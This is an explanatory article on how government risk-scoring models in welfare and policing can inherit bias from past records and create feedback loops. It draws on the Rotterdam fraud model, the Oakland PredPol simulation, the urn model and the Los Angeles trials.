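# Bias and self-fulfilling predictions in government decision systems that learn from past data

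## How government systems learn from records of past decisions

Many public bodies use statistical models to help make decisions. A police force may rank neighbourhoods by the chance of a burglary, a court may receive an estimate of how likely a defendant is to miss trial, and a benefits office may use a model to pick which claims inspectors will check. Developers build most of these models by machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in past cases that went with a given result and applies them to new cases. The past cases are called the training data, and the recorded result, such as an arrest or a finding of fraud, is called the label. For each new person, claim or place, the model produces a risk score, a number that estimates how likely that result is.

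Officials create government records while deciding whom to stop, search or investigate, so the records show fraud only where someone looked for it. A model that learns from these records can repeat the biases of the people who made them. Once in use, the model also steers officials towards certain cases, which become the next records. This cycle, in which a model's output shapes the data that developers later use to train or judge it, is called a feedback loop.

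Government decision systems vary widely. Dutch police use a tool named the Criminality Anticipation System to forecast where and when incidents are likely. It had no check for bias when the Netherlands Court of Audit examined it for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022). American judges consult risk scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count that put over 60 per cent of the US population in jurisdictions with such tools. Some systems involve no learning. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), the risk profile for Dutch student grants was a points formula that multiplied a factor for the type of education by the sum of two other factors, and any result of 80 or more meant "very high risk".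 *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, found comparatively few independent evaluations of deployed systems.

### A welfare-fraud model in Rotterdam

The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked dozens of cities for the inner workings of their fraud models, and only Rotterdam handed over the model itself. The city refused to release the training data, then accidentally disclosed it in the source code of a file of charts.

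Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to help choose whom to investigate. According to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated before. Each was labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud", with about half in each group. The labels did not distinguish deliberate from accidental breaches, so someone who misunderstood a form got the same label as someone who cheated on purpose.

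Besides the label, the data contained 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, the length of the person's last relationship and 54 subjective judgements by caseworkers. Any remark in the caseworker's comment field became a 1 and an empty field became a 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

The training program built 500 decision trees from these data. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, here up to nine, that ends in a value. Each new tree corrects some of the errors of the earlier trees, and the trees' combined values are rescaled to give a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials then ranked every recipient by score. The top tenth counted as high risk, and roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked people were investigated in an average year. This kind of cut-off is called a threshold. Amsterdam, which developed a similar model, used a fixed score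 as its threshold and sent applications above 0.56 to an investigator, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

In both cities, a high score led an official to review the case but did not by itself stop anyone's benefit. In Rotterdam, some officials asked for bank statements, while others visited homes and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to cuts, large repayment demands or the loss of the benefit. Rotterdam retrained the model every year on the results of investigations, which came from random samples, themed checks (such as all the men in one postcode) and the model's own selections.

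### Three faults in the records

A label may record what officials did instead of what people did, and arrest is the usual example. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that arrests are a poor measure of the risk of committing a crime if some groups are much more likely than others to be arrested for certain offences. Amsterdam's label was "investigation worthy", an official's opinion of an application, and the city admitted that its staff's labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Collecting more cases does not fix this, because each new case has the same kind of label.

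Proxies would be a problem even if every label were right. A proxy is a seemingly neutral input that stands in for a protected characteristic. Rotterdam's model had no field for ethnicity, but about 20 of its inputs measured language. To test their effect, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, one in which everybody had poor Dutch and one in which everybody had good Dutch, with everything else unchanged. The model flagged people in the poor-Dutch copy about 2.2 times as often. The city's own audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, had warned in *gekleurde technologie* that low literacy could act as a proxy and skew the results, and had judged the safeguards insufficient.

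Records are also incomplete because officials learn an outcome only when an earlier decision lets them observe it, a problem known as selective labels. A judge finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a toy example of how such data can mislead a model. The model accepts only people with a certain trait, and everyone it accepts turns out well. Retraining on the accepted people therefore pushes the weight on that trait to the highest value allowed, whatever is true of the people turned away. Rotterdam's training data had a similar problem. Based on their share of welfare recipients, about 880 people under 27 should have appeared in the data, but only 52 did. Being young still raised the risk score more than any other characteristic.

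### Ways to count the errors

The table below shows the percentages that Lighthouse Reports published for Amsterdam's original model as rounded counts for 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and worth investigating | 209 | 354 |
| Flagged, with nothing wrong | 137 | 177 |
| Not flagged, but worth investigating | 261 | 243 |
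| Not flagged, with nothing wrong | 393 | 226 |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did nothing wrong whom the model flags. For Dutch applicants that is 137 out of 530 (137 plus 393), or 26 per cent; for non-Dutch applicants it is 177 out of 403, or 44 per cent. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who did nothing wrong. For Dutch applicants that is 137 out of 346, or 40 per cent; for non-Dutch applicants it is 177 out of 531, or 33 per cent. On the same data, then, the model was more likely to flag an innocent applicant who was not Dutch, but its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Both rates rest on officials' opinions about which applications were worth investigating, so a bias in those opinions would affect all these figures.

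A model is calibrated if, among cases scored at 30 per cent, about 30 per cent have the predicted outcome. Rotterdam's model was unlikely to be calibrated, because about half the people in its training data had broken a rule, against 21 per cent in a sample that the city picked at random. A model trained on such data will tend to overstate the risk of an ordinary recipient. This matters less when officials take the 1,000 highest scores, since the order can be right even if the scores are too high, but it matters a lot when they use a fixed threshold. In Amsterdam, more than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas the old process had flagged around 7 per cent of recipients. The model flagged too many people when the city tried it on live applications in 2023.

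### Two districts with the same amount of fraud

Biased records can produce a biased model, a danger people often sum up as "bias in, bias out". Whether they do depends on what the model counts, as a small invented example shows.

North and South are two districts with 1,000 benefit claimants each. In both, 5 per cent of claims are wrong. Officials distrust North, so they check 400 randomly chosen claimants there and only 100 in South. They record 20 wrong claims in North and 5 in South.

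A model that counts recorded cases per resident gets 20 in 1,000 for North and 5 in 1,000 for South, so it rates North four times as risky. The difference arises entirely because officials made 400 checks in North and 100 in South. A model that learns the rate of cases per check gets 5 per cent for both districts (20 in 400 and 5 in 100), so the officials' distrust of North does not affect its ratings.

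The second method also has a weakness when officials don't pick claims at random. Suppose they have some skill and check the most suspicious claims first. In each district, the top 100 claims contain 20 wrong ones and the top 400 contain 36. The 100 checks in South have a hit rate of 20 per cent, while the 400 in North, which include many less suspicious claims, have a hit rate of 9 per cent. The model that learns from checks therefore rates South as more than twice as risky. The model that counts cases per resident still rates North as worse, because officials found 36 cases there and 20 in South.

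Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved a general version of this. In their model, a police officer searches a pedestrian if the chance of finding contraband, judged from recorded facts and from unrecorded impressions such as the person's behaviour, is at least *c*. For African Americans the officer uses a lower threshold, *c* − *τ*, where *τ* measures the officer's bias. As *τ* grows, officers search more African Americans on weaker suspicion, and the share of those searches that find contraband falls or stays level. An algorithm trained only on the people searched then gives African Americans lower risk scores, which Rambachan and Roth call bias reversal. If the developer instead records everyone the police did not search as carrying no contraband, or trains the algorithm to predict the search itself, the algorithm inherits the officers' bias and gives African Americans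 higher scores.

They illustrated the theory with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which contain over 350,000 searches. They selectively deleted searches to make data sets with more or less bias, and the predictions shifted in the directions the theory implies. The proof requires that officers act on information missing from the data and honestly record what each search found. It fails if officers plant evidence or overlook it.

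Patrol models and welfare models can therefore go wrong in different ways. A typical patrol model learns from the number of crimes recorded in each place, but not from the hours officers spent looking without finding any. In this data, a street without patrols looks like a street without crime, so the model can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. This effect is stronger for offences that officers usually discover themselves than for those the public usually reports, because reported incidents can enter the records without a patrol.

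Rotterdam's model learned both from investigations that found fraud and from those that did not, so heavy checking of one group would not in itself have raised that group's scores. However, the way people were selected for investigation could have biased the model. If most of the men in the data had been chosen at random and most of the women had been investigated after tip-offs, the women would show more fraud per check even if the two groups behaved identically, and the model would learn to associate women with fraud. Rotterdam declined to give details of how it had selected the people in the data, so nobody outside the city can say which groups this affected.

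But the route depends on the label and the sample, so the one I linked to patrols can also apply to a welfare agency.

*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes a national child-welfare model in Latin America that produced monthly lists of the 5 per cent of children with the highest estimated risk. In practice, it directed caseworkers to children who resembled those in past caseloads. It rated children who were citizens as high risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children. Many migrant children in the country lacked the identity number needed to appear in the data.

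### Merton's bank and two kinds of confirmation

The idea that a prediction can make itself come true is much older than machine learning. The sociologist Robert Merton named it in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) and illustrated it with an invented bank run. In 1932 the Last National Bank is sound, but a false rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms other depositors, and the bank fails, which makes the rumour true. Merton contrasted this with forecasts about Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. He wrote that self-fulfilling prophecies sustain a "reign of error" because the prophet can cite the actual course of events as proof.

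Merton's main concern was racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes. Shut out of the unions and of many jobs, thousands of Black workers took work from employers whose workers were on strike, which gave the unionists evidence for their claim. Merton argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking. His evidence was that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries whose unions began to admit Black workers.

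In Merton's two stories, the predicted events really happen. The bank fails, and the workers cross the picket line. Public records can also appear to confirm a prediction when nobody's conduct has changed. VICE reported an example from Amnesty International's work on a Dutch police project called Sensing, which flagged passing cars. Police recorded their investigations of flagged cars as relating to "mobile banditry" even when the flag was a mistake, so anyone who later consulted the database would find many records that seemed to support the original suspicion. North's four-to-one lead in recorded fraud likewise reflects a change in the records, not in people's conduct.

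Austria's employment service may have caused some of the unemployment it predicted. It scored jobseekers on their employment prospects, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) reports that women, older people and disabled people systematically received lower scores, which reduced their access to support programmes. If that support would have helped them find work, some of them stayed unemployed because of their scores.

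The two kinds of confirmation call for different tests. Random checks, which inspect cases picked by chance rather than by score, can show that a prediction is true only in the records. In Rotterdam they gave a figure of 21 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the training data. If a prediction has brought about the outcome it predicted, a random check will only confirm it. Detecting this requires comparing people who were treated differently, as Merton did with the unions.

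A prediction can also prevent the outcome it predicts. Merton mentioned this only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". Computer scientists use the term "performative prediction" for predictions that alter what they predict. In a review of research on the subject, *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) give the example of a hospital that identifies patients likely to return and arranges follow-up care that keeps them well. The prediction then looks wrong because the hospital used it to prevent their return.

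### Where a feedback loop acts

Pagan and colleagues sorted feedback loops by the part of the process that a decision changes. They found five types in the research literature:

- A sampling loop changes who turns up next time. If a university admits few applicants from one group, others in that group may stop applying, and in the extreme case the group disappears from the pool.
- An individual loop changes the person or place itself. Where inspectors visit a site often, violations there may fall; where they never go, violations may rise.
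- In a feature loop the decision alters the inputs to the next prediction. Rotterdam's model used dozens of measures of people's appointments and other contact with the welfare office, so an investigation that led to more appointments could have moved a person's next score, whatever it found.
- An outcome loop changes the result that the model is meant to predict. A jobseeker who loses a training place because of a low score may stay unemployed for longer. The loop closes only if that result later goes into training or evaluating the model.
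- A model loop (Pagan and colleagues call it an "ML model" loop) decides which cases enter the data at all. Police record crime in the neighbourhoods they patrol, and Rotterdam's yearly retraining drew partly on people whom the previous model had selected.

Individual and outcome loops can change people's lives so that a prediction comes true, while feature and model loops can make a prediction look true without changing the people it describes. An agency may have several loops at the same time, which makes it hard to tell from the records alone which ones are operating.

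Feedback loops can also reduce bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video site where two groups of users were equally interested in a video, but the site's initial data understated one group's interest. The error shrank to almost nothing as the site recorded how people responded to its recommendations. This correction depended on a steady supply of new, accurate information about the misjudged group. A fraud office that investigates only high scorers gets no such information about the people it doesn't investigate.

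## The view that these systems repeat past enforcement and then confirm it

Critics of predictive policing argue that forecasts based on police records mostly predict police activity, and that when police send patrols where the forecasts direct, the patrols produce new records that seem to confirm the forecasts. Kristian Lum and William Isaac made the best-known version of this argument in *To predict and serve?* (2016), where they wrote that such software "is predicting future policing, not future crime".

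The view has two parts, and one could be true without the other. A model may reproduce the uneven enforcement in the records it learns from. Its output may also prevent later records from correcting the error, or make the error grow.

Human analysts often used the same data to decide where patrols went, and in many cases that also led to unequal policing. But the public could expect a police chief to justify those decisions. Lum and Isaac argued that when a computer makes the ranking, responsibility shifts to a machine that looks scientific and race-neutral, which gives biased policing undeserved legitimacy.

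### Drug crime in Oakland

To show that police records misrepresent crime, a researcher needs a local measure of crime that does not come from the police, and for most offences there isn't one. Lum and Isaac chose drug offences because a national health survey collects data on Americans' drug use, whether or not they have had contact with the police. They applied the 2011 survey to a synthetic population of Oakland, California (computer-generated residents matching the city's demographics) to estimate how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs.

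The estimates differed greatly from the police data. In 2010, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them. Estimated drug use was spread across the city and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors of patrol forecasts, on the police's drug-crime records and noted which squares it would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. Black people would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. The patrols would have gone almost exclusively to poorer, minority neighbourhoods,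 according to *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016), a summary on the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's website.

That result involves no feedback, because the simulated patrols added nothing to the records. To study the loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra incidents into the next day's forecast. Compared with the original data, the extra incidents steadily widened the gap in predicted crime rates between targeted squares and other areas. Because the 20 per cent figure was assumed, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but not its likely size. It also leaves out any drug crime that the patrols might have deterred.

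The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson called the study "hypothetical" because Oakland did not use PredPol and police did not typically use the software for drug crime. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that later analysed PredPol, also noted that the study involved no actual predictions. Lum and Isaac replied in The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* that the idea was not remote. Oakland had budgeted $158,400 for PredPol before its police department cancelled the plan, partly because of concerns about minority neighbourhoods. Hamden, Connecticut, had asked vendors to bid for a contract to predict drug crime and gang activity.

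Other critics questioned the comparison itself, because the survey-based estimates place drug use where people live, and people also take drugs elsewhere. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac answered that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing, and that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at places such as parties and nightclubs. This answer is incomplete, because people who take drugs at nightclubs are not at home. Still, people's movements around a city seem unlikely to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

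The choice of offence matters more, because drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so the records depend heavily on where officers look. PredPol said it left drug offences and traffic citations out of its predictions for this reason. The Oakland result is therefore from a case where one would expect the problem to be worst, and it does not carry over directly to burglary or car theft, which victims often report. Lum and Isaac reply that reports are uneven too, since some communities trust the police less or want less policing.

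### PredPol's aftershock formula

PredPol's founders adapted their method from models of earthquakes. An earthquake makes further tremors nearby more likely for a while, and a burglary may likewise raise the chance of another on the same street. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set out the formula in a paper that also reported a fall in crime during a trial in Los Angeles. They divided each policing area into boxes of 150 by 150 metres, and calculated a crime rate for each box:

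λ(t) = μ + Σ θω exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

- λ(t) is the predicted rate of crime in the box at time t, for example in crimes per day.
- μ is the background rate, the part of the risk that stays constant. The program estimates it from the crimes recorded in the box over the past 365 days.
- tᵢ is the time of an earlier recorded crime in the box, and the sign Σ means that the formula adds one term for every such crime.
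- θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off directly. It has to be below 1 for a run of aftershocks to die out by itself.
- ω sets how quickly the added risk fades. The factor exp(−ω(t − tᵢ)) equals 1 at the moment of the crime and shrinks towards 0 as time passes.

Suppose that θ is 0.3 and ω is 0.1 per day (both numbers are invented). A burglary then immediately raises the predicted rate in its box by 0.03 crimes per day, and a week later this increase has shrunk to about 0.015. Over time, the increase adds up to 0.3 crimes, which is the value of θ.

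The program estimates how much of the recorded crime is background and how much is aftershock. It starts with a guess at μ, θ and ω and uses it to calculate the probability that each crime was set off by an earlier one. It then uses those probabilities to calculate better values, and repeats the two steps until the values stop changing. In the trials it did this at four every morning, ranked the boxes, and put the top 20 on a map for officers to patrol when they had time.

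PredPol cited the formula's lack of inputs for race or income as a protection against bias. Like other typical patrol models, the formula also has no input for patrol hours. If officers discover an offence in a box, the aftershock term immediately raises the box's predicted rate, and the same offence can raise the background rate for as long as it stays in the 365 days of data. Mohler and colleagues note that the model does not account for police interrupting a run of crimes.

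### The urn model

Lum and Isaac had shown the loop in a simulation of one city. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) wanted to prove why it happens, so they modelled the problem as an urn of coloured balls. Mathematicians use such urns to study processes in which early results influence later ones.

A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. The balls in the urn stand for what the police believe about crime: the share of red balls is the share of crime they think happens in A, and the black balls do the same for B. Every day goes as follows:

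1. The officer draws a ball at random and patrols the area of that colour. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, A has a 60 per cent chance of getting the patrol.
2. The officer may discover an incident there. The probability of this is the area's true crime rate.
3. After a discovery, the officer puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. Otherwise the officer only puts the ball back.

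Ensign and colleagues wanted each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, so that an area with 30 per cent of the crime would get 30 per cent of the patrols.

Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate, so an even split is correct. An officer who chose between them each morning by tossing a fair coin would find about as many incidents in each, and the police would learn that the areas were alike. But in the urn model, the share of red balls settles in the long run at a random value. That value follows a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over the numbers between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends on the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely.

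This happens because of early luck. After a first discovery in A, the urn holds two red balls and one black, so the next patrol goes to A with a probability of two-thirds, which makes A the more likely place for the next discovery. The police learn nothing about B on days when the officer is in A. As the urn fills, each new ball changes the proportions less, so the split settles close to where the early discoveries put it.

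The more balls the urn starts with, the more its long-run mix depends on the starting mix rather than on chance. In the invented districts of North and South, wrongdoing was equally common, but officials had recorded 20 cases in North and 5 in South because they checked North harder. If those records were the starting balls, North's long-run share of patrols would average 80 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The four-to-one imbalance would not grow on average, but no amount of patrolling would correct it.

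If the crime rates differ even slightly, the long-run result is more extreme. Ensign and colleagues give the example of a 10 per cent chance of finding an incident in A and 11 per cent in B. B should get 11 of every 21 patrols, or about 52 per cent, but they prove that B ends up with all of them. When half the balls are black, B gets half the patrols but 52.4 per cent of the discoveries, so its share of the balls tends to rise. When 80 per cent are black, B gets 81.5 per cent of the discoveries. B's share of the new balls is always larger than its share of the old ones until it reaches 100 per cent.

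But the proof is about the limit, and with rates this close the urn takes a very long time to approach it. A's count grows roughly in proportion to B's count to the power 10/11. If the urn started with many balls, split evenly, B's count would have to grow about 30-billion-fold before B received 90 per cent of the patrols. Over any period that matters to a police force, an urn with such similar areas would mostly preserve the split in the old records. This supports the claim that these systems repeat past enforcement more than the claim that they make it worse.

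Larger differences in crime speed up the feedback. Discarding old records does too, because each new discovery then makes up more of the total. PredPol's method uses only recent data. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving every ball a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day, and ran the urn model 1,000 times with the Oakland data, for 1,000 simulated days each time.

Ensign and colleagues started with the two regions that had the most recorded drug incidents, 609 in one and 379 in the other. They put one ball in the urn for each incident, using a different colour for each region. For the true crime rates they used Lum and Isaac's survey-based estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day. If patrols matched those rates, the first region should have received 56.7 per cent of them, but in the urn model its share moved towards 100 per cent. They report similar results when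 no balls are removed, although the urn's arithmetic implies that the change is slower in that case.

They also compared the busiest region with one picked at random, which had only 7 recorded incidents. The randomly picked region had an estimated 2.36 incidents of drug use a day, which was 39 per cent of the pair's total. It had about 1 per cent of the pair's records, and it too lost all its patrols.

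They also ran PredPol's own algorithm on these regions for a simulated year, using the previous 180 days of records to make each forecast. Across 300 runs, the shares fluctuated widely and did not settle at the correct figure, so the algorithm failed to learn the true rates. But the shares did not rise steadily to 100 per cent, as they did in the urn model.

### Adding the crimes that the public reports

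The urn so far contains only discovered incidents, which officers find where they are sent, but real police forces also get calls from the public. Ensign and colleagues therefore let reports from both areas add balls every day, wherever the officer is.

The effect can be worked out by hand for Oakland's two busiest regions. Give discovered and reported incidents a weight of one half each, and let x be the busier region's share of patrols. Its reports add 3.69 × 0.5 = 1.845 balls a day, and its discoveries add 1.845x on average, since they happen only when the officer is there. The other region gets 1.41 from reports and 1.41(1 − x) from discoveries. The urn settles when the busier region's share of the new balls equals its share of patrols:

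x = (1.845 + 1.845x) / (4.665 + 0.435x)

This rearranges to 0.435x² + 2.82x − 1.845 = 0, which has one solution between 0 and 1, at x = 0.599. The busier region ends up with about 60 per cent of the patrols, which is still more than the correct 56.7 per cent but far less than 100. The same calculation for the busiest region and the randomly chosen one gives the second row of this table.

| Busiest region compared with | Recorded incidents at the start | Correct share for busiest region | Discovered incidents only | Reported incidents at equal weight |
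|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-busiest region | 609 and 379 | 56.7% | 100% | 59.9% |
| Randomly chosen region | 609 and 7 | 61.0% | 100% | 65.9% |

The starting counts of 609, 379 and 7 do not appear in the equation. Once reports have any weight, the old records lose their influence in the long run, and even the region with 7 incidents eventually gets about a third of the patrols. This is a strong point in favour of the defenders of these systems. The strength of the remaining loop depends on the mix of discovered and reported incidents. If discovered incidents had 90 per cent of the weight, the busier of the top two regions would settle at about 78 per cent of the patrols. A forecast for burglary should therefore suffer much less than one for drug possession. Ensign and colleagues conclude that reports can weaken the loop but cannot remove it without a correction, and they propose discarding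 some of the discovered incidents.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The model has two areas and one officer, and the police keep only a count of incidents. Officers discover crime and residents report it at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues think this assumption favors predictive policing, because real officers may search harder in some areas than in others. Other simplifications make the loop look stronger. For example, patrols in the model never deter anyone. If they did, discoveries would fall in the area with the most patrols, and some of the patrols would move away.

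The argument depends most on the assumption about reports, which is doubtful. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá, Colombia, using surveys that asked residents of each district whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had reported it. Predicted hotspots disappeared from high-crime districts where few victims reported and appeared in districts with high or medium crime and more reporting. This happened even without police feedback. So a force that relies on reports may avoid the bias in its own patrols but take on bias from uneven reporting, which can leave people who distrust the police with too little protection.

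These findings come from simulations, not from observing a police force at work. Researchers now treat the Oakland study and the urn model as the start of a line of research. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, credit Lum and Isaac with bringing the problem to light. They apply the method to Baltimore and compare predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing.

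### Records made by unlawful policing

In the urn model, every ball represents a real crime. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) argue in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* that many American police records are too unreliable for that assumption. By "dirty data" they mean records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including false reports, planted evidence and manipulated statistics.

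In New York, such practices distorted records in both directions. More than a hundred retired police captains and higher-ranking officers said in a survey that pressure to cut crime had led some supervisors and commanders to manipulate crime figures. Commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which lowered the count of serious crimes. Some officers also planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. Statisticians can't easily correct for this because the records don't show which entries are false.

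Planted evidence also rules out the bias reversal that Rambachan and Roth described. An officer who plants drugs turns a fruitless search into a successful one, so a model trained on search results rates the group he targets as more dangerous.

Richardson and colleagues found thirteen places where police had developed or used a predictive system while under a government investigation or a court-monitored agreement over corrupt, biased or illegal practices. In nine of these, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or inform the system. In the other four, the researchers could not tell whether it was.

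Chicago is the strongest case for this view. From 2012 its police used versions of the Strategic Subject List, which scored people on their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Several of its inputs were counts of arrests, including drug arrests, and an arrest does not require a conviction. Federal investigators examined Chicago police records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The version of the list published in 2017 included 398,684 people, among them 56 per cent of the city's Black men under 30. The model also counted how often a person had been shot, which is not open to the same doubt as the arrest counts.

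The link is less direct in New Orleans. The Department of Justice found that police there had improperly targeted and arrested transgender residents, sometimes with fabricated evidence, and had used an old "crimes against nature" law. People convicted under that law made up about 40 per cent of the local sex-offender register, and 80 per cent of them were Black. From 2012 to 2018 the city used software from the data company Palantir that drew on police reports, calls for service and officers' notes on people they had stopped. City documents described the people the software identified as overwhelmingly young, Black and male. Richardson and colleagues suspect that biased records contributed to this, but accept there could be other explanations.

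Maricopa County, Arizona, shows how records of biased policing could reach another agency's predictive system. In 2013 a federal court found that the sheriff's office had made unconstitutional, racially biased stops of Latino drivers. The office has no known predictive system, but it shares data with city police forces in the county. Mesa's police force, one of these, signed a three-year contract with PredPol in 2016. There is no evidence that Mesa's forecasts used the sheriff's records, but outsiders cannot rule it out without public documents.

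These cases establish a risk, but Richardson and colleagues did not compare any system's predictions with and without the suspect records, so they cannot say how far the records changed a forecast. In most places they could not confirm that the records were used at all. P. Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-author of the Los Angeles trials, tested the effect of bad records in a simulation described by Semsar and colleagues. He removed between 2 and 20 per cent of crimes from real data, as if officers had downgraded them, or added the same proportions. Adding 10 per cent was enough to noticeably change the values in the aftershock model, whereas removals had to reach a substantial level to do so. The test did not examine whether misconduct concentrated in a few neighbourhoods would send patrols to the wrong places.

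Some offences hardly appear in police data. Richardson and colleagues cite surveys that found white-collar crime affected about 25 per cent of American households, compared with 7.37 per cent for property crime and 1.06 per cent for violent crime. The figures come from separate surveys with different definitions, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. But if police rarely investigate fraud by the well-off, software that learns from police records will keep pointing to street crime.

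Richardson and colleagues also include the public in the loop. Residents who often see police in a poor neighbourhood may come to think the people there are dangerous, and call the police about harmless behaviour. Officers then decide whether to make an arrest and how to record the incident. A study of calls to New York City's complaints line found that they rose most sharply in low-income communities of colour where the most white residents had moved in. Summonses and arrests were three times as likely there as in neighbourhoods without such an influx. The study does not show that police patrols caused the calls, since new neighbours may complain more for many reasons.

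If policing influences who calls, however, the urn model's most hopeful result becomes less secure. In the model, reports reduced the busier Oakland region's share of patrols from 100 per cent to 60 only because they came in at the true crime rate wherever officers went. The makers of HunchLab, another forecasting product, relied on the same idea when they described calls for service as free of enforcement bias. Richardson and colleagues would keep records from periods of unlawful policing out of predictive systems altogether. Many of the legal agreements they reviewed ordered police to improve how they collect data, but none restricted the use of data already collected.

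## The view that algorithms improve on the human decisions they replace

Defenders of these systems accept that a model trained on official records can be biased, but they argue that critics should ask whether people fare better under the algorithm than under the official it replaces. Ensign and colleagues judged the urn model against a split of patrols in exact proportion to crime, which no police force achieves. If a city drops its forecasting software, an analyst or a sergeant will choose which streets to patrol, usually from the same records. Semsar and colleagues later simulated the comparison between algorithm and official for Baltimore.

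Much of the support for this view comes from research on officials who decide without algorithms. The economists Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan describe American criminal justice as inconsistent, error-prone and unequal. Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and one judge's decisions vary from day to day. Before trial, judges release many high-risk people and jail low-risk ones. Ashesh Rambachan studied bail decisions in New York City and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges there make systematic mistakes when they predict misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

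Human error alone doesn't prove that an algorithm would do better. For that, someone has to compare the two on the same cases.

### Two kinds of map in Los Angeles

Between November 2011 and January 2013, three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department took part in a trial of PredPol's aftershock formula. Each day the algorithm and a police analyst separately drew up a map of 20 boxes to patrol for burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Officers received one of the two maps at random and did not know whether the algorithm or the analyst had made it. After dropping the days when the analyst was away, the researchers had 510 days to compare across the three divisions.

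Mohler and colleagues report that the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts did in Los Angeles and in a parallel trial in Kent, England. The algorithm's effect on crime is less certain. With an average amount of patrol time, crime in Los Angeles fell by 7.4 per cent when police used the algorithm's maps and by 3.5 per cent when they used the analysts'. Only the first fall was statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish that it was larger than the second.

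Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) examined the trial's arrest records in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* to find out whether the software had also changed whom officers arrested. The table gives their main results, with percentages calculated from their counts of Black, Latino and white people arrested. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so they scaled up its arrest counts for algorithm days to match.

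| Division | Map drawn by | Black and Latino share of all arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Arrests per 100 crimes inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | Analyst | 80.4% | 33 | 14.9 |
| Foothill | Algorithm | 80.0% | 61 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | Analyst | 72.4% | 34 | 7.0 |
| North Hollywood | Algorithm | 72.4% | 57 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | Analyst | 96.1% | 102 | 10.3 |
| Southwest | Algorithm | 97.3% | 208 | 10.7 |

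Across whole divisions, the ethnic mix of arrests hardly differed between the two kinds of day. If the maps had no effect, differences at least this large would occur about 70 per cent of the time (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not rise significantly in any division.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm's accuracy, because its boxes contained about twice as many crimes as the analysts' in two divisions and three times as many in Foothill. Arrests per crime stayed about the same in North Hollywood and Southwest, and fell in Foothill. The researchers take this as a sign of fairness, reasoning that a crime in an algorithm's box should be no more likely to lead to an arrest than one in an analyst's box.

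Brantingham and colleagues also object that the Oakland simulation used drug offences, whereas most patrol forecasts rely on crimes that victims report. With reported crimes, any feedback would send officers towards the places people call from. This fits the urn model's results for reported incidents. But they did not test this separately, and they write that pessimism "may be warranted" if a system uses arrests, discretionary offences or personal information.

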